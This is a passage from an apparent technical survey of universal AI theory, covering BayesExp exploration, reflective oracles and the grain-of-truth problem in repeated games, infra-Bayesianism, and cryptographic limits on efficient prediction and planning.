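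It is based on BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013. At step $t$, BayesExp computes how much it would expect the weights of the environments to change within an effective horizon if it acted only to learn about its environment. If the result exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent explores for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of AIXI's policy and checks again.

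Exact BayesExp is in $\Delta_3$, because it follows exactly optimal policies in both modes. Leike replaces these with approximations whose errors shrink over time: at most $2^{-t}$ for collecting rewards, and $\varepsilon_t/2$ for exploring. The resulting agent is limit computable, and Lattimore's proof of weak asymptotic optimality still goes through. It requires that

$$\varepsilon_t \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{t\,\varepsilon_t} \to 0,$$

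where $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ is the effective horizon at step $t$ for the tolerance $\varepsilon_t$. The second condition keeps exploration rare. There is only a limited amount to learn about an environment with a short program, and each exploration phase is expected to yield at least about $\varepsilon_t$ of it. The number of phases up to step $t$ is therefore at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon_t$, and each lasts $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. Up to a constant that depends on the environment, the ratio is the fraction of time that the agent spends exploring.

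With a discount of 0.95 and $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt t$, an exploration phase lasts 135 steps after a million steps, and the ratio of its length to $t\varepsilon_t$ is about 0.14. After 100 million steps, a phase lasts 180 steps and the ratio is 0.018. With discount weights of $1/k^2$, the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so the condition that this ratio tends to zero fails. No agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal when the horizon grows this fast.

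An agent that explores by seeking the percepts with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, can also choose an uninformative action if its percept probabilities sum to less than 1. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely environments. Going left produces a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other, each with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. Going right produces a 0 with probability 0.5 in both environments, and otherwise nothing. Without normalization, left has an entropy of about 0.43 bits and right has 0.5, so the agent goes right and learns nothing. After normalization, left has an entropy of 1 bit and right has none, so the agent goes left. With a finite horizon, the normalized agents still have limit-computable $\varepsilon$-optimal policies.

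Asymptotic optimality is a questionable goal because it gives the agent no reason to avoid traps. Once the agent is in a trap, all actions are equally bad, so every action is optimal. An agent that must succeed in every environment even has to enter the traps it finds, since any of them might contain a large reward. Leike credits Toby Ord with the dilemma that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

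## 2015 to 2025: environments as complex as the agent

AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so the mixture does not include a game between two AIXIs. A predictor that succeeds on a whole class of environments usually lies outside that class, by the earlier diagonal arguments. An agent built on such a predictor can learn about simpler systems, but it has no exact hypothesis about agents like itself or about a world that contains it.

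More computing power does not close this gap. A predictor with a halting oracle could determine which ordinary programs run forever, but not which programs that use a halting oracle do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that to model its world in full detail, an agent inside that world would need a model of itself as big as the whole agent. A full model of the world would also take too long to run. If an agent takes a billion steps to choose an action, an exact step-by-step simulation of its world takes at least a billion steps per action, which leaves no time for anything else.

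### Two players who predict each other

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two programs that play this game with unlimited computing power and know each other's source code. If each program predicts the other's choice by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

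Even without this loop, the players could not both predict correctly. If player 1 is going to choose heads and player 2 predicts this, player 2 chooses tails. But if player 1 predicts that, it chooses tails too.

Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomize. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. The theory starts from an explicit list of players, whereas an AIXI-style agent should be able to discover other agents as an ordinary part of its environment.

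### The grain of truth

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players can learn to play an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and acts optimally given them. The main condition is that each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Play then eventually resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy.

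The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the optimal strategies for players with beliefs over that same class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player cooperates or defects. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For each round $t$, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until round $t$ or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. It also contains the strategy that never defects first.

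A player who expects an opponent from this class should cooperate until a defection seems likely enough, and then defect forever. That strategy is also in the class, so the class contains a grain of truth. Adding tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, removes this property, because a player might then gain by returning to cooperation after a defection, which the original strategies never do.

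Researchers found impossibility results for larger classes. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that if players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense, then in many repeated games each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. Matching pennies shows why in the deterministic case. If both players learned to predict each other's moves, both would win every round, which is impossible, so at least one must use a strategy that the other cannot learn.

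Nachbar later generalized the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). For a large class of games, no beliefs let players learn every strategy in a suitably diverse class that also contains their own best responses. Norman replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) that players only have to learn optimal play, not every possible strategy. He shows that they can learn it in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players benefit from making compatible choices.

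### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano resolve the mutual prediction problem with a reflective oracle. A query to the oracle consists of a program $M$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and it asks whether $M$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The program may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and it must satisfy two conditions:

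$$\Pr[M(x)=1] > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is } 1, \qquad \Pr[M(x)=0] > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is } 0.$$

If neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or randomize. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.3 and no for every $p$ above 0.5, but it may answer either way for $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5.

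A program can query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and both answers are allowed. With a threshold of 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

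A program could try to defeat the oracle by asking the same question many times and reversing the majority answer. This fails because the program's probability of outputting 1 still changes continuously with the oracle's probability of answering yes. As the oracle's probability rises from 0 to 1, the program's falls from 1 to 0, so the program's probability must equal the threshold at some point.

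The oracle has to be consistent on all queries at once, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. They consider an infinite table with an answer probability for every query and an output probability for every program. A rule then corrects the table:

- If a program's output probability is above the threshold in a query, the corrected answer is yes. If it is below, the corrected answer is no. If they are equal, every answer probability is allowed.
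- The corrected output probability of a program is the average over the possible results of its next step, with the old table supplying the probabilities of the oracle's answers.

A table may have many valid corrections, because ties leave some entries free. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that some table is one of its own corrections. The answer probabilities in this table define a reflective oracle. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove a closely related result, that every finite game has an equilibrium.

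### How the oracle produces an equilibrium

An agent with two actions can choose between them with a single query. Let $U(\text{heads})$ and $U(\text{tails})$ be the expected utilities of the actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent queries the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(U(\text{heads}) - U(\text{tails}) + 1\bigr).$$

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The agent therefore asks the oracle whether it exceeds 1/2, and chooses heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. If both actions are equally good, the oracle may randomize, and either choice is optimal.

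In matching pennies, let $r$ and $s$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. Player 1 wins with probability $s$ by choosing heads and $1-s$ by choosing tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability $s$. The corresponding probability for player 2 is $1-r$. If $s$ were above 1/2, player 1 would always choose heads, so player 2 would always choose tails and $s$ would be 0. A similar contradiction rules out $s$ below 1/2. If $s$ were 1/2 but $r$ were not, player 2 would strictly prefer one side, so $s$ would be 0 or 1. The only consistent solution is $r = s = 1/2$, and the randomness comes entirely from the oracle.

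Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general result that the agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies its conditions on their queries. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. So when there are several equilibria, which one the agents play depends on the oracle. For example, if two drivers have to choose the same side of the road, one reflective oracle can make both choose the left and another can make both choose the right.

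### Reflective versions of Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, use the oracle to build a predictor that can predict environments containing itself. A hypothesis is a program that reads the sequence so far and outputs the next bit. Some programs never output anything, so the predictor replaces each program with one that always finishes.

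1. Ask the oracle whether the original program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2.
2. Toss a coin. If it lands heads, output the oracle's answer.
3. If it lands tails, replace the threshold with 3/4 after a yes or 1/4 after a no, and continue in the same way, halving the interval each time.

The answers are the binary digits of the original program's probability of outputting 1, and the new program outputs the $k$th digit with probability $2^{-k}$. If the original probability is 5/8, or 0.101 in binary, the new program outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8, or 5/8. If the original program may run forever, the oracle divides the probability of that happening between the outputs 0 and 1.

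To predict the next bit, the predictor draws a program at random, accepts it with the probability the program assigns to the sequence so far, and otherwise starts over. It then runs the accepted program to produce the next bit. This method is correct but slow. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, it typically takes on the order of $2^{100}$ attempts, even if the oracle answers instantly.

The predictor converges to perfect predictions in every environment that a program can run with the oracle. One such environment always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Ordinary predictors fail in that environment, but this predictor's probability for each bit becomes 1/2, which is correct. Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective AIXI in the same way. If it learns that its environment contains other reflective AIXIs, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium with them. The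 researchers acknowledge that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world, and they expect real systems to need uncertainty about mathematical facts when predicting other predictors.

### A class that contains its own optimal agents

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this construction to solve the grain-of-truth problem. They fixed one reflective oracle and considered all environments that a program can run using coin tosses and this oracle. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability, so the probabilities of the next percept always add up to one.

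They prove that a universal mixture over this class can belong to the class. For every environment in the class, including the mixture, a program with the oracle can also follow an exactly optimal policy. The program estimates the value of each action and uses an oracle query to compare them. This avoids the problem of ties, which can make exact optimality harder than prediction for AIXI. A computable game against other agents of the same kind is therefore an environment in the class, and each agent assigns it a positive probability.

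This has some practical meaning because the oracle is easier to approximate than its existence proof suggests. Leike and colleagues construct a limit-computable oracle by searching through finite tables of answers. At level $k$, a table covers the first $k$ queries and rounds each answer probability to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The search runs the programs in these queries for $k$ steps and checks the table for violations. If it finds none, it extends the table to the next level. If no valid extension exists, it backtracks.

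Each level has only finitely many tables, and at least one chain of valid tables is infinite, so the entries at every level eventually stop changing. The optimal agents for computable games are therefore limit computable too. This also proves that a reflective oracle cannot in general decide whether programs halt, even though it answers questions about their output. However, the search time has no useful limit. Level 10 already has $1{,}025^{10}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible tables.

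A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that players will reach an equilibrium if they don't know the game. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies. Player 1 repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always chooses heads, so player 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds and player 2 wins 1/3. Each player's prior gives a high probability to an environment in which any departure from its current policy leads to zero reward forever. Their rewards are high enough that neither ever takes that risk. Both act optimally according to their beliefs, but this is not an equilibrium, because player 1 could win every round by always choosing heads.

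Thompson sampling avoids this outcome by adding exploration. The agent samples an environment from its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then samples again. If all agents in a game do this, the probability that each agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response goes to 1. The agents may still respond badly in situations that never arise, because they get no evidence about those situations. The result also relies on asymptotic optimality, which does not protect agents from traps.

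### Bayesian players in known games

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues complete Kalai and Lehrer's original program. They note that the 2016 paper focused on Thompson sampling and did not fully prove the result for Bayesian players in known repeated games. They also extend reflective oracles from bits to larger sets of symbols, so that players can have different sets of actions.

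The new proof needs a single strategy that represents a player's uncertainty about an opponent and gives every strategy in the class at least a fixed positive share of its probability. A weighted sum of all strategies is the natural choice, but if the weights add up to less than one, computing the next action's probability requires dividing by a quantity that a program can only approach from below. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that uses its own source code to query the oracle for its own completed probabilities, then divides by those. Querying the oracle avoids an infinite loop because the program never runs itself.

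With these beliefs, Bayesian players in a known, computable, infinitely repeated game almost surely come to play approximately like an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. They do not need to know that their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies with very heavy discounting, they end up playing approximately as if they were tossing fair coins.

This is consistent with Nachbar's theorem because one of its conditions fails. The theorem requires that for every randomized strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomized strategy gives at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy without such a counterpart. At step $t$, it queries the oracle for the $t$th program's action and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is the $t$th program for some $t$, and at step $t$ it takes an action that the constructed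 strategy never takes.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result in 2001. If small random real numbers are added to the rewards in matching pennies, the two actions almost never have equal values, so rational players don't randomize. They then either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit a predictable opponent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many strategies and environments, so it does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle can also make the two actions' values exactly equal by adjusting the probabilities of programs that run forever.

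The most questionable assumption is that all players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify in general, though they suggest it might fit members of a common culture or parts of one mind. The assumption is more natural for an agent that uses the oracle to predict itself, such as their version of Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead of planning them.

### The cost of the oracle

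None of these papers provides an efficient agent, because the oracle does most of the computation, including the planning. For example, suppose a program can quickly simulate a known environment from any history. To choose between two actions, the agent queries the oracle about a program that simulates each action and continues to the horizon, making a similar query for each later choice. The query at the last step compares the expected rewards directly, so the last action is optimal. By backward induction, every earlier action is optimal too.

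The agent thus needs only one query per action. With a horizon of 100 steps, the program in that query makes about 200 further queries. But planning in such environments can be PSPACE-hard, so the oracle must be able to solve PSPACE-hard problems, even if it only covers polynomial-time programs. If a polynomial-time program could replace this oracle, every problem in PSPACE would have a polynomial-time algorithm, though possibly a randomized one. The reflective agent stays in the same class as its predictor because both use the same powerful oracle.

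*Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* describes computable oracles that answer questions about programs with a sufficiently short running time. These programs can consult the same oracle. Such oracles could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, but the article does not construct one.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano show how to compute an oracle's answers to a finite set of queries. If the set contains $n$ queries, and the programs in them make at most $B$ further queries from the same set, a Nash equilibrium of a game with $n(2B+1)$ players provides a consistent oracle. For 100 queries and a limit of 10, the game has 2,100 players. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds Nash equilibria in general. Agents that worked this way would spend nearly all their time computing the oracle, and could only play games much simpler than their own computers.

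### Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

An agent can also do without an exact model of its environment. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The hypothesis describes the regularities the agent can represent and leaves everything else open. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case over the set. Wyeth and Hutter use the same worst-case rule when they treat missing probability as ignorance.

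Suppose player 1 in matching pennies faces an opponent that is too complex for player 1 to model exactly but chooses heads in every third round. Player 1 can still have a true hypothesis about the opponent, one that specifies heads in those rounds and allows any behavior in the others. Player 1 then chooses heads in every third round and tosses a coin in the others. If the opponent cannot predict the coin, player 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds on average, however much computation the opponent uses.

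The agent gives up rewards that depend on what its hypotheses leave out. If the opponent also chooses heads in 90% of the remaining rounds, always choosing heads would win about 93% of all rounds, but Player 1 will not do this unless another of its hypotheses covers the pattern. Worst-case reasoning also complicates updating, because to keep following its original plan, the agent must account for the utility it could have received in histories that did not occur.

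Infra-Bayesianism doesn't make planning easier in the worst case either. An ordinary environment model is the special case of a set with one distribution, so planning with efficiently computable hypotheses is still PSPACE-hard. With infra-Bayesianism, an agent with simple hypotheses can get guarantees in complex environments, but a fast agent still needs hypotheses for which planning is easy.

### Agents much smaller than their world

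The big world hypothesis is that the world is much larger than any agent in it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) considers this idea for an agent that is a computation running inside its environment. The environment performs every step of the agent's computation along with everything else that happens, so the agent can't expect to contain a complete model of the environment.

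A small agent may do best by learning continually. Suppose an environment has 2,000 random blocks of 500 bits each. It repeats one block for 10,000 steps, then moves to the next, and the agent has to predict each bit. The blocks total a million bits, but the agent can store only 1,000. If it memorizes each new block by overwriting an old one, it guesses for the first 500 steps of each block and is right afterward, so it predicts 97.5% of the bits correctly. If it stops learning after the first two blocks, it predicts only about 50% of the bits in the others correctly.

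The successful agent never converges to a fixed predictor, because its memory has to keep changing. It also cannot meet AIXI's standard of optimality. An agent with enough memory to store all the blocks could eventually predict every bit, but no agent with 1,000 bits of memory can match it. A designer can compare the small agent only with others that have similar resources, and which of these is best may depend heavily on the environment.

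## 1990 to 2026: cryptography and the limits of efficient prediction

Cryptography provides the clearest examples of environments that are far simpler than the agent but still infeasible to predict. Unlike a diagonal sequence, a single cryptographic environment can cause every fast predictor to fail on nearly every run.

### A hidden seed

A one-way function takes little time to compute, but no polynomial-time program can invert it on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since factoring the product seems hard. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. If they exist, so do pseudorandom generators. These are programs that stretch a short random seed into a long sequence of bits that no polynomial-time test can tell apart from coin tosses.

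Suppose an environment picks a random 128-bit seed, hides it from the agent, and uses it to run a pseudorandom generator. Each percept is one bit of the generator's output, and the agent's actions do not affect the bits. A laptop can produce a million of these percepts in well under a second.

A common score for a predictor is its log loss. A predictor that gives probability $p$ to the percept that arrives loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. This is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 0.014 bits for 0.99. Over a whole sequence, the losses add up to $\log_2(1/P)$, where $P$ is the probability the predictor gives to the sequence.

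A mixture that gives all $2^{128}$ seeds equal weight loses at most 128 bits in total, however many percepts there are. This is because the true seed predicts every percept with certainty, so the mixture gives the whole sequence a probability of at least $2^{-128}$. Each percept rules out about half the remaining seeds, and after about 140 percepts the true seed is almost certainly the only one left.

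A feasible predictor loses about one bit per percept, or about a million bits over a million percepts. If it could guess the next bit correctly 51% of the time, a program could use it to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. Over a million bits, the predictor would be right about 510,000 times on the generator's output, compared with about 500,000 times, give or take a thousand, on coin tosses. Finding the seed by brute force means trying up to $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, seeds. Trying them all at $10^{18}$ per second would take about 11 trillion years.

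Formally, $2^{128}$ is a constant, so brute force still counts as polynomial time in the length of the history. The loss bounds for speed priors are consistent with this example because the constants in their running times likewise include the time needed to search for the seed.

An environment can defeat every polynomial-time predictor only if its seeds grow. Suppose it runs in phases, and in phase $k$ it draws a fresh $k$-bit seed and produces $k^3$ bits from it. By the end of phase 128 it has produced about 68 million bits. A predictor that knows the environment's program and has unlimited time loses at most $1 + 2 + \cdots + 128 = 8{,}256$ bits on them. A fast predictor can search through the short seeds, but the phases with seeds of up to 40 bits produce only about 1% of those bits. The environment's program is short and never changes, so the difficulty does not come from having to learn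 a long program.

### Running an environment and computing its probabilities

If one-way functions exist, the hidden seed also shows that an environment can be efficiently samplable without being efficiently evaluable. Sampling a run takes one seed and one pass of the generator, but the probability of a history is the fraction of all seeds that produce it. A program that could compute these fractions could also predict the next bit, by dividing the probability of the history followed by a 1 by the probability of the history alone. After 200 percepts, this ratio is almost certainly 0 or 1, so even a rough estimate of it would be enough to predict the bit.

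Russell Impagliazzo proved the general version of this fact in 1992. Efficient programs can estimate the output probabilities of efficient samplers if and only if one-way functions do not exist. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) cites this result.

Each seed on its own defines an environment that is efficiently evaluable in the strictest sense, since all its probabilities are 0 or 1. But the mixture over seeds is hard to compute, so a designer who admits only efficiently evaluable environments to the agent's class can still end up with an infeasible predictor. Context tree weighting avoids this problem because its trees share parts, but the seeds of a good generator have no shared structure that a fast program could use.

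### Universal extrapolation

In 1990, Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin studied a general form of this prediction problem, which they called universal extrapolation. Given any efficient sampler and the beginning of its output, the task is to draw a continuation with approximately the right probabilities. By their theorem, this is possible in polynomial time if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

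Extrapolation would break every one-way function. If a program can compute a function $f$ quickly, a sampler can choose a random $x$ and print $f(x)$ followed by $x$. An extrapolator given only $f(x)$ must continue with an input that $f$ maps to $f(x)$, which means inverting $f$.

To prove the converse, we can view the sampler as a function that maps its coin tosses to the first $i$ percepts. If no function is one-way, an efficient program can invert this function. It finds coin tosses that would have produced the history, runs the sampler again with those tosses, and reads off the next percept. The tosses must also be representative. If 900 of the 1,000 toss sequences that fit the history lead to a 1, the program should return one of those 900 about 90% of the time. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had solved this problem in 1989 by proving that if efficient programs can find some input for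 typical outputs of every function, they can also draw an almost uniformly random input from those that produce the output.

This procedure needs the sampler's code, which an agent in an unknown environment does not have. The solution is to extrapolate a universal computer that runs a random program for at most $t$ steps. This is Solomonoff's mixture with a time limit. If the true source has a program of $s$ bits that runs within the limit, the mixture gives every sequence at least $2^{-O(s)}$ times its true probability. Just as the 128-bit seed cost at most 128 bits, not knowing the source costs on the order of $s$ bits in total. After about

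$$m = O\!\left(\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2\,\delta}\right)$$

observations, the predicted probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones at all but a fraction $\delta$ of the positions. For a source with a 1,000-bit program and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this is about a million observations, up to a constant factor.

Impagliazzo and Levin gave few details, and later researchers made little use of their idea for decades. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) gave the first written proof of a central proposition about estimating the probabilities of the time-limited mixture. The precise results involve functions that are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, though not necessarily at all large ones. They also guarantee success only on typical histories, so an extrapolator may fail on rare ones.

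### Compression is as hard as prediction

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity $K^t(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that for some polynomial $p$, every efficient program gets $K^t$ wrong on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of all $n$-bit strings. The result holds for any polynomial time limit $t(n)$ that exceeds $n$ by at least a fixed percentage.

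Liu and Pass first use hardness to construct a one-way function. Their function takes a number $\ell$ and a string of bits, runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for $t$ steps, and returns $\ell$ together with the output. Someone with an inverter for this function could find the complexity of a string $z$ by using it to look for a program of length 1 that prints $z$, then one of length 2, and so on until the inverter finds one.

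The inverter is reliable only on typical outputs of the function, whereas $z$ is a uniformly random string. But every $n$-bit string has a program only slightly longer than itself, so the function outputs each string, paired with its true complexity, with at least $1/n$ of the uniform probability $2^{-n}$, up to a constant factor. An inverter that fails rarely enough on the function's outputs must therefore also succeed on most random strings.

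In the other direction, a program that computes $K^t$ can recognize the output of a pseudorandom generator, because the output has a short, fast description (the seed and the generator's code) and a truly random string almost never does. This older argument requires a program that is correct on every string. A program that is correct on only 99.9% of strings could be wrong on all the generator's outputs. If 128-bit seeds produce 256-bit strings, for example, at most one string in $2^{128}$ is an output. Liu and Pass solve this with generators whose outputs are only a few bits longer than the seed and keep nearly all of its randomness. These outputs are common enough that the program cannot be wrong on nearly all of them.

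For most strings, the length of the shortest description is easy to estimate. Fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-bit strings have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself, so a program that always answers "1,000" is usually close. The hard part is finding the exceptions, the strings with a pattern. Liu and Pass show that if one-way functions exist, no efficient program does substantially better than this trivial estimate. A fast program that could reliably detect patterns in data would therefore break all complexity-based cryptography.

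### Learning in a world without one-way functions

In 1995, Impagliazzo described five possible worlds consistent with what complexity theorists can prove. One of them, Pessiland, has problems in NP that are hard on average but no one-way functions. He considered it the worst of the five because it has neither fast algorithms for NP nor secure encryption. Hirahara and Nanashima's 2023 paper shows that machine learning would work very well there.

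They study a source with a hidden state of $s$ bits. An efficient random process selects the state at the start, and it can change after every observation. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient program learns to predict every such source from about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ observations. Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum had a similar result in 2006, but their learner had to know the source's code and needed on the order of $s/(\varepsilon^4\delta^2)$ observations. For $s = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the number of observations drops from about a billion to about a million, up to constants.

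The running time is exponential in the computational depth of the data, the extra description length that a time limit requires:

$$\mathrm{depth}^t(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{Q^t(x)} - K(x),$$

where $Q^t(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under the time-limited mixture and $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$ without a time limit. Efficient processes rarely produce deep strings, because the probability of a depth above $k$ is at most about $t \cdot 2^{-k}$. With $t$ equal to a million, a depth above 40 occurs about once in a million runs, up to a constant.

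Hirahara and Nanashima also consider a learner that must choose an action after each prediction. Suppose the next bit is 1 with probability 2/3. A learner that draws its guess from the correct distribution is right only 5/9 of the time, because it sometimes guesses 0. If it instead draws many samples and guesses the more frequent bit, it is right 2/3 of the time. They prove that this approach works for general losses, as long as the number of possible outcomes is modest. The learner's choices do not influence later observations, so it is an AIXI-style agent with a horizon of one step.

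Even Pessiland has hard environments when the horizon is longer. If a formula game draws its formulas from a distribution on which satisfiability is hard, every fast agent misses a substantial share of the rewards.

### Predicting every efficient source

The 2023 algorithm works for most sources that an efficient process would create, but not all. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, an October 2026 survey, some sequences from a source with an $s$-bit program have depth proportional to $s$. For these sequences, extrapolating from the full history takes time exponential in $s$, which is no better than brute force.

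Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, removed this exception under the stronger assumption that an efficient program can estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity for every string. They divide the history into blocks. The universal computer receives all the finished blocks as input, and the predictor only has to draw a continuation that agrees with the current block.

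The depths of the blocks, each measured given the earlier blocks, provably add up to little more than the depth of the whole sequence. If a sequence has a depth of 1,000 and consists of 1,000 blocks, the average block contributes about one bit plus a term of order $\log t$. Since the running time is exponential in the depth of a block, it is polynomial in $t$ for most blocks. The predictions also stay accurate, because the total loss over all $b$ blocks exceeds the source's own randomness by at most about $s + b\log t$ bits, and this excess is small per observation if the blocks are long enough.

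This gives a polynomial-time predictor for every source with an $s$-bit program that runs within $t$ steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about $s\,n^2/(\varepsilon^6\delta^5)$ observations of $n$ bits each. With one-bit observations, $s = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that is about $10^{14}$ observations. A second version needs only about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$, or a million with the same values, but it must be given the length of the sequence in advance and takes time $t^{O(1/\delta)}$. The survey lists as an open problem whether one algorithm can run in fully polynomial time with the smaller number of observations.

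The assumption behind both versions would also make one-way functions impossible. The assumption holds if all NP problems are easy on average, but nobody knows whether the converse is true. Two questions in the survey are whether efficiently estimating time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity would make NP easy on average, and whether efficiently computing it exactly would make P equal to NP. A positive answer would link prediction to planning, at least in deterministic environments, because an agent that could compress data this well could also find good sequences of actions efficiently.

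### The cost to an agent

If the hidden-seed environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action matches the next bit, an agent with unlimited time identifies the seed after about 140 steps and is right from then on. A fast agent is right about half the time on almost every run. The task requires no planning, so the difference in reward comes entirely from prediction.

If one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor works for all efficiently samplable environments, and no efficient AIXI-style agent is near-optimal in all of them. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) points out that the result holds even if the predictor can make polynomially many observations and needs only constant accuracy.

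Quantum computers would break the candidate one-way functions based on factoring, but Liu and Pass also list candidates based on lattice problems, for which no such attack is known. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* extends the limit to quantum predictors and to sources that emit quantum states. It shows that if one-way puzzles exist, no polynomial-time quantum algorithm is a universal predictor for these sources. An efficient quantum program can generate a one-way puzzle together with a solution, but no efficient quantum program can solve one, and checking a solution may also be infeasible.

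Cryptography also makes planning hard in typical cases. Suppose some one-way function $f$ permutes the $n$-bit strings. An environment shows the agent a uniformly random string $y$ and gives a reward of 1 if the agent enters the $x$ with $f(x) = y$. Every percept probability is easy to compute, but while an optimal agent always gets the reward, a fast agent almost never does. Planning is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which leaves open whether hard situations are common, but in this environment nearly all of them are hard.

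### Ordinary environments

Many real environments contain some pseudorandom percepts. For example, a robot connected to a network receives encrypted traffic that it can't predict without the key. It rarely needs to predict this traffic, and may only have to know that a message arrived, how long it was and who sent it. A component that is hard to predict matters only if the agent's utility depends on it.

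The success of machine learning does not contradict these impossibility results. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* explains that they concern learners that must handle every function a modest-sized circuit can compute. Secure cryptography also rules out learners that only have to do slightly better than chance, on average over functions and inputs that efficient processes generate. Nobody has shown that the learning algorithms used in practice meet even this weaker requirement, or used them to break standard cryptographic assumptions.

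Smaller classes can be much easier to learn, as with the suffix trees of MC-AIXI and Vovk's class of sources. In 2016, Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues found a learner for circuits of constant depth built from "and", "or" and "not" gates and gates that count modulo a fixed prime. It takes slightly more than polynomial time and must choose the inputs on which it sees the circuit's output. It is an open problem whether a learner can learn these circuits in less than exponential time from random examples alone. An agent that can run experiments may therefore have an advantage over a passive predictor.

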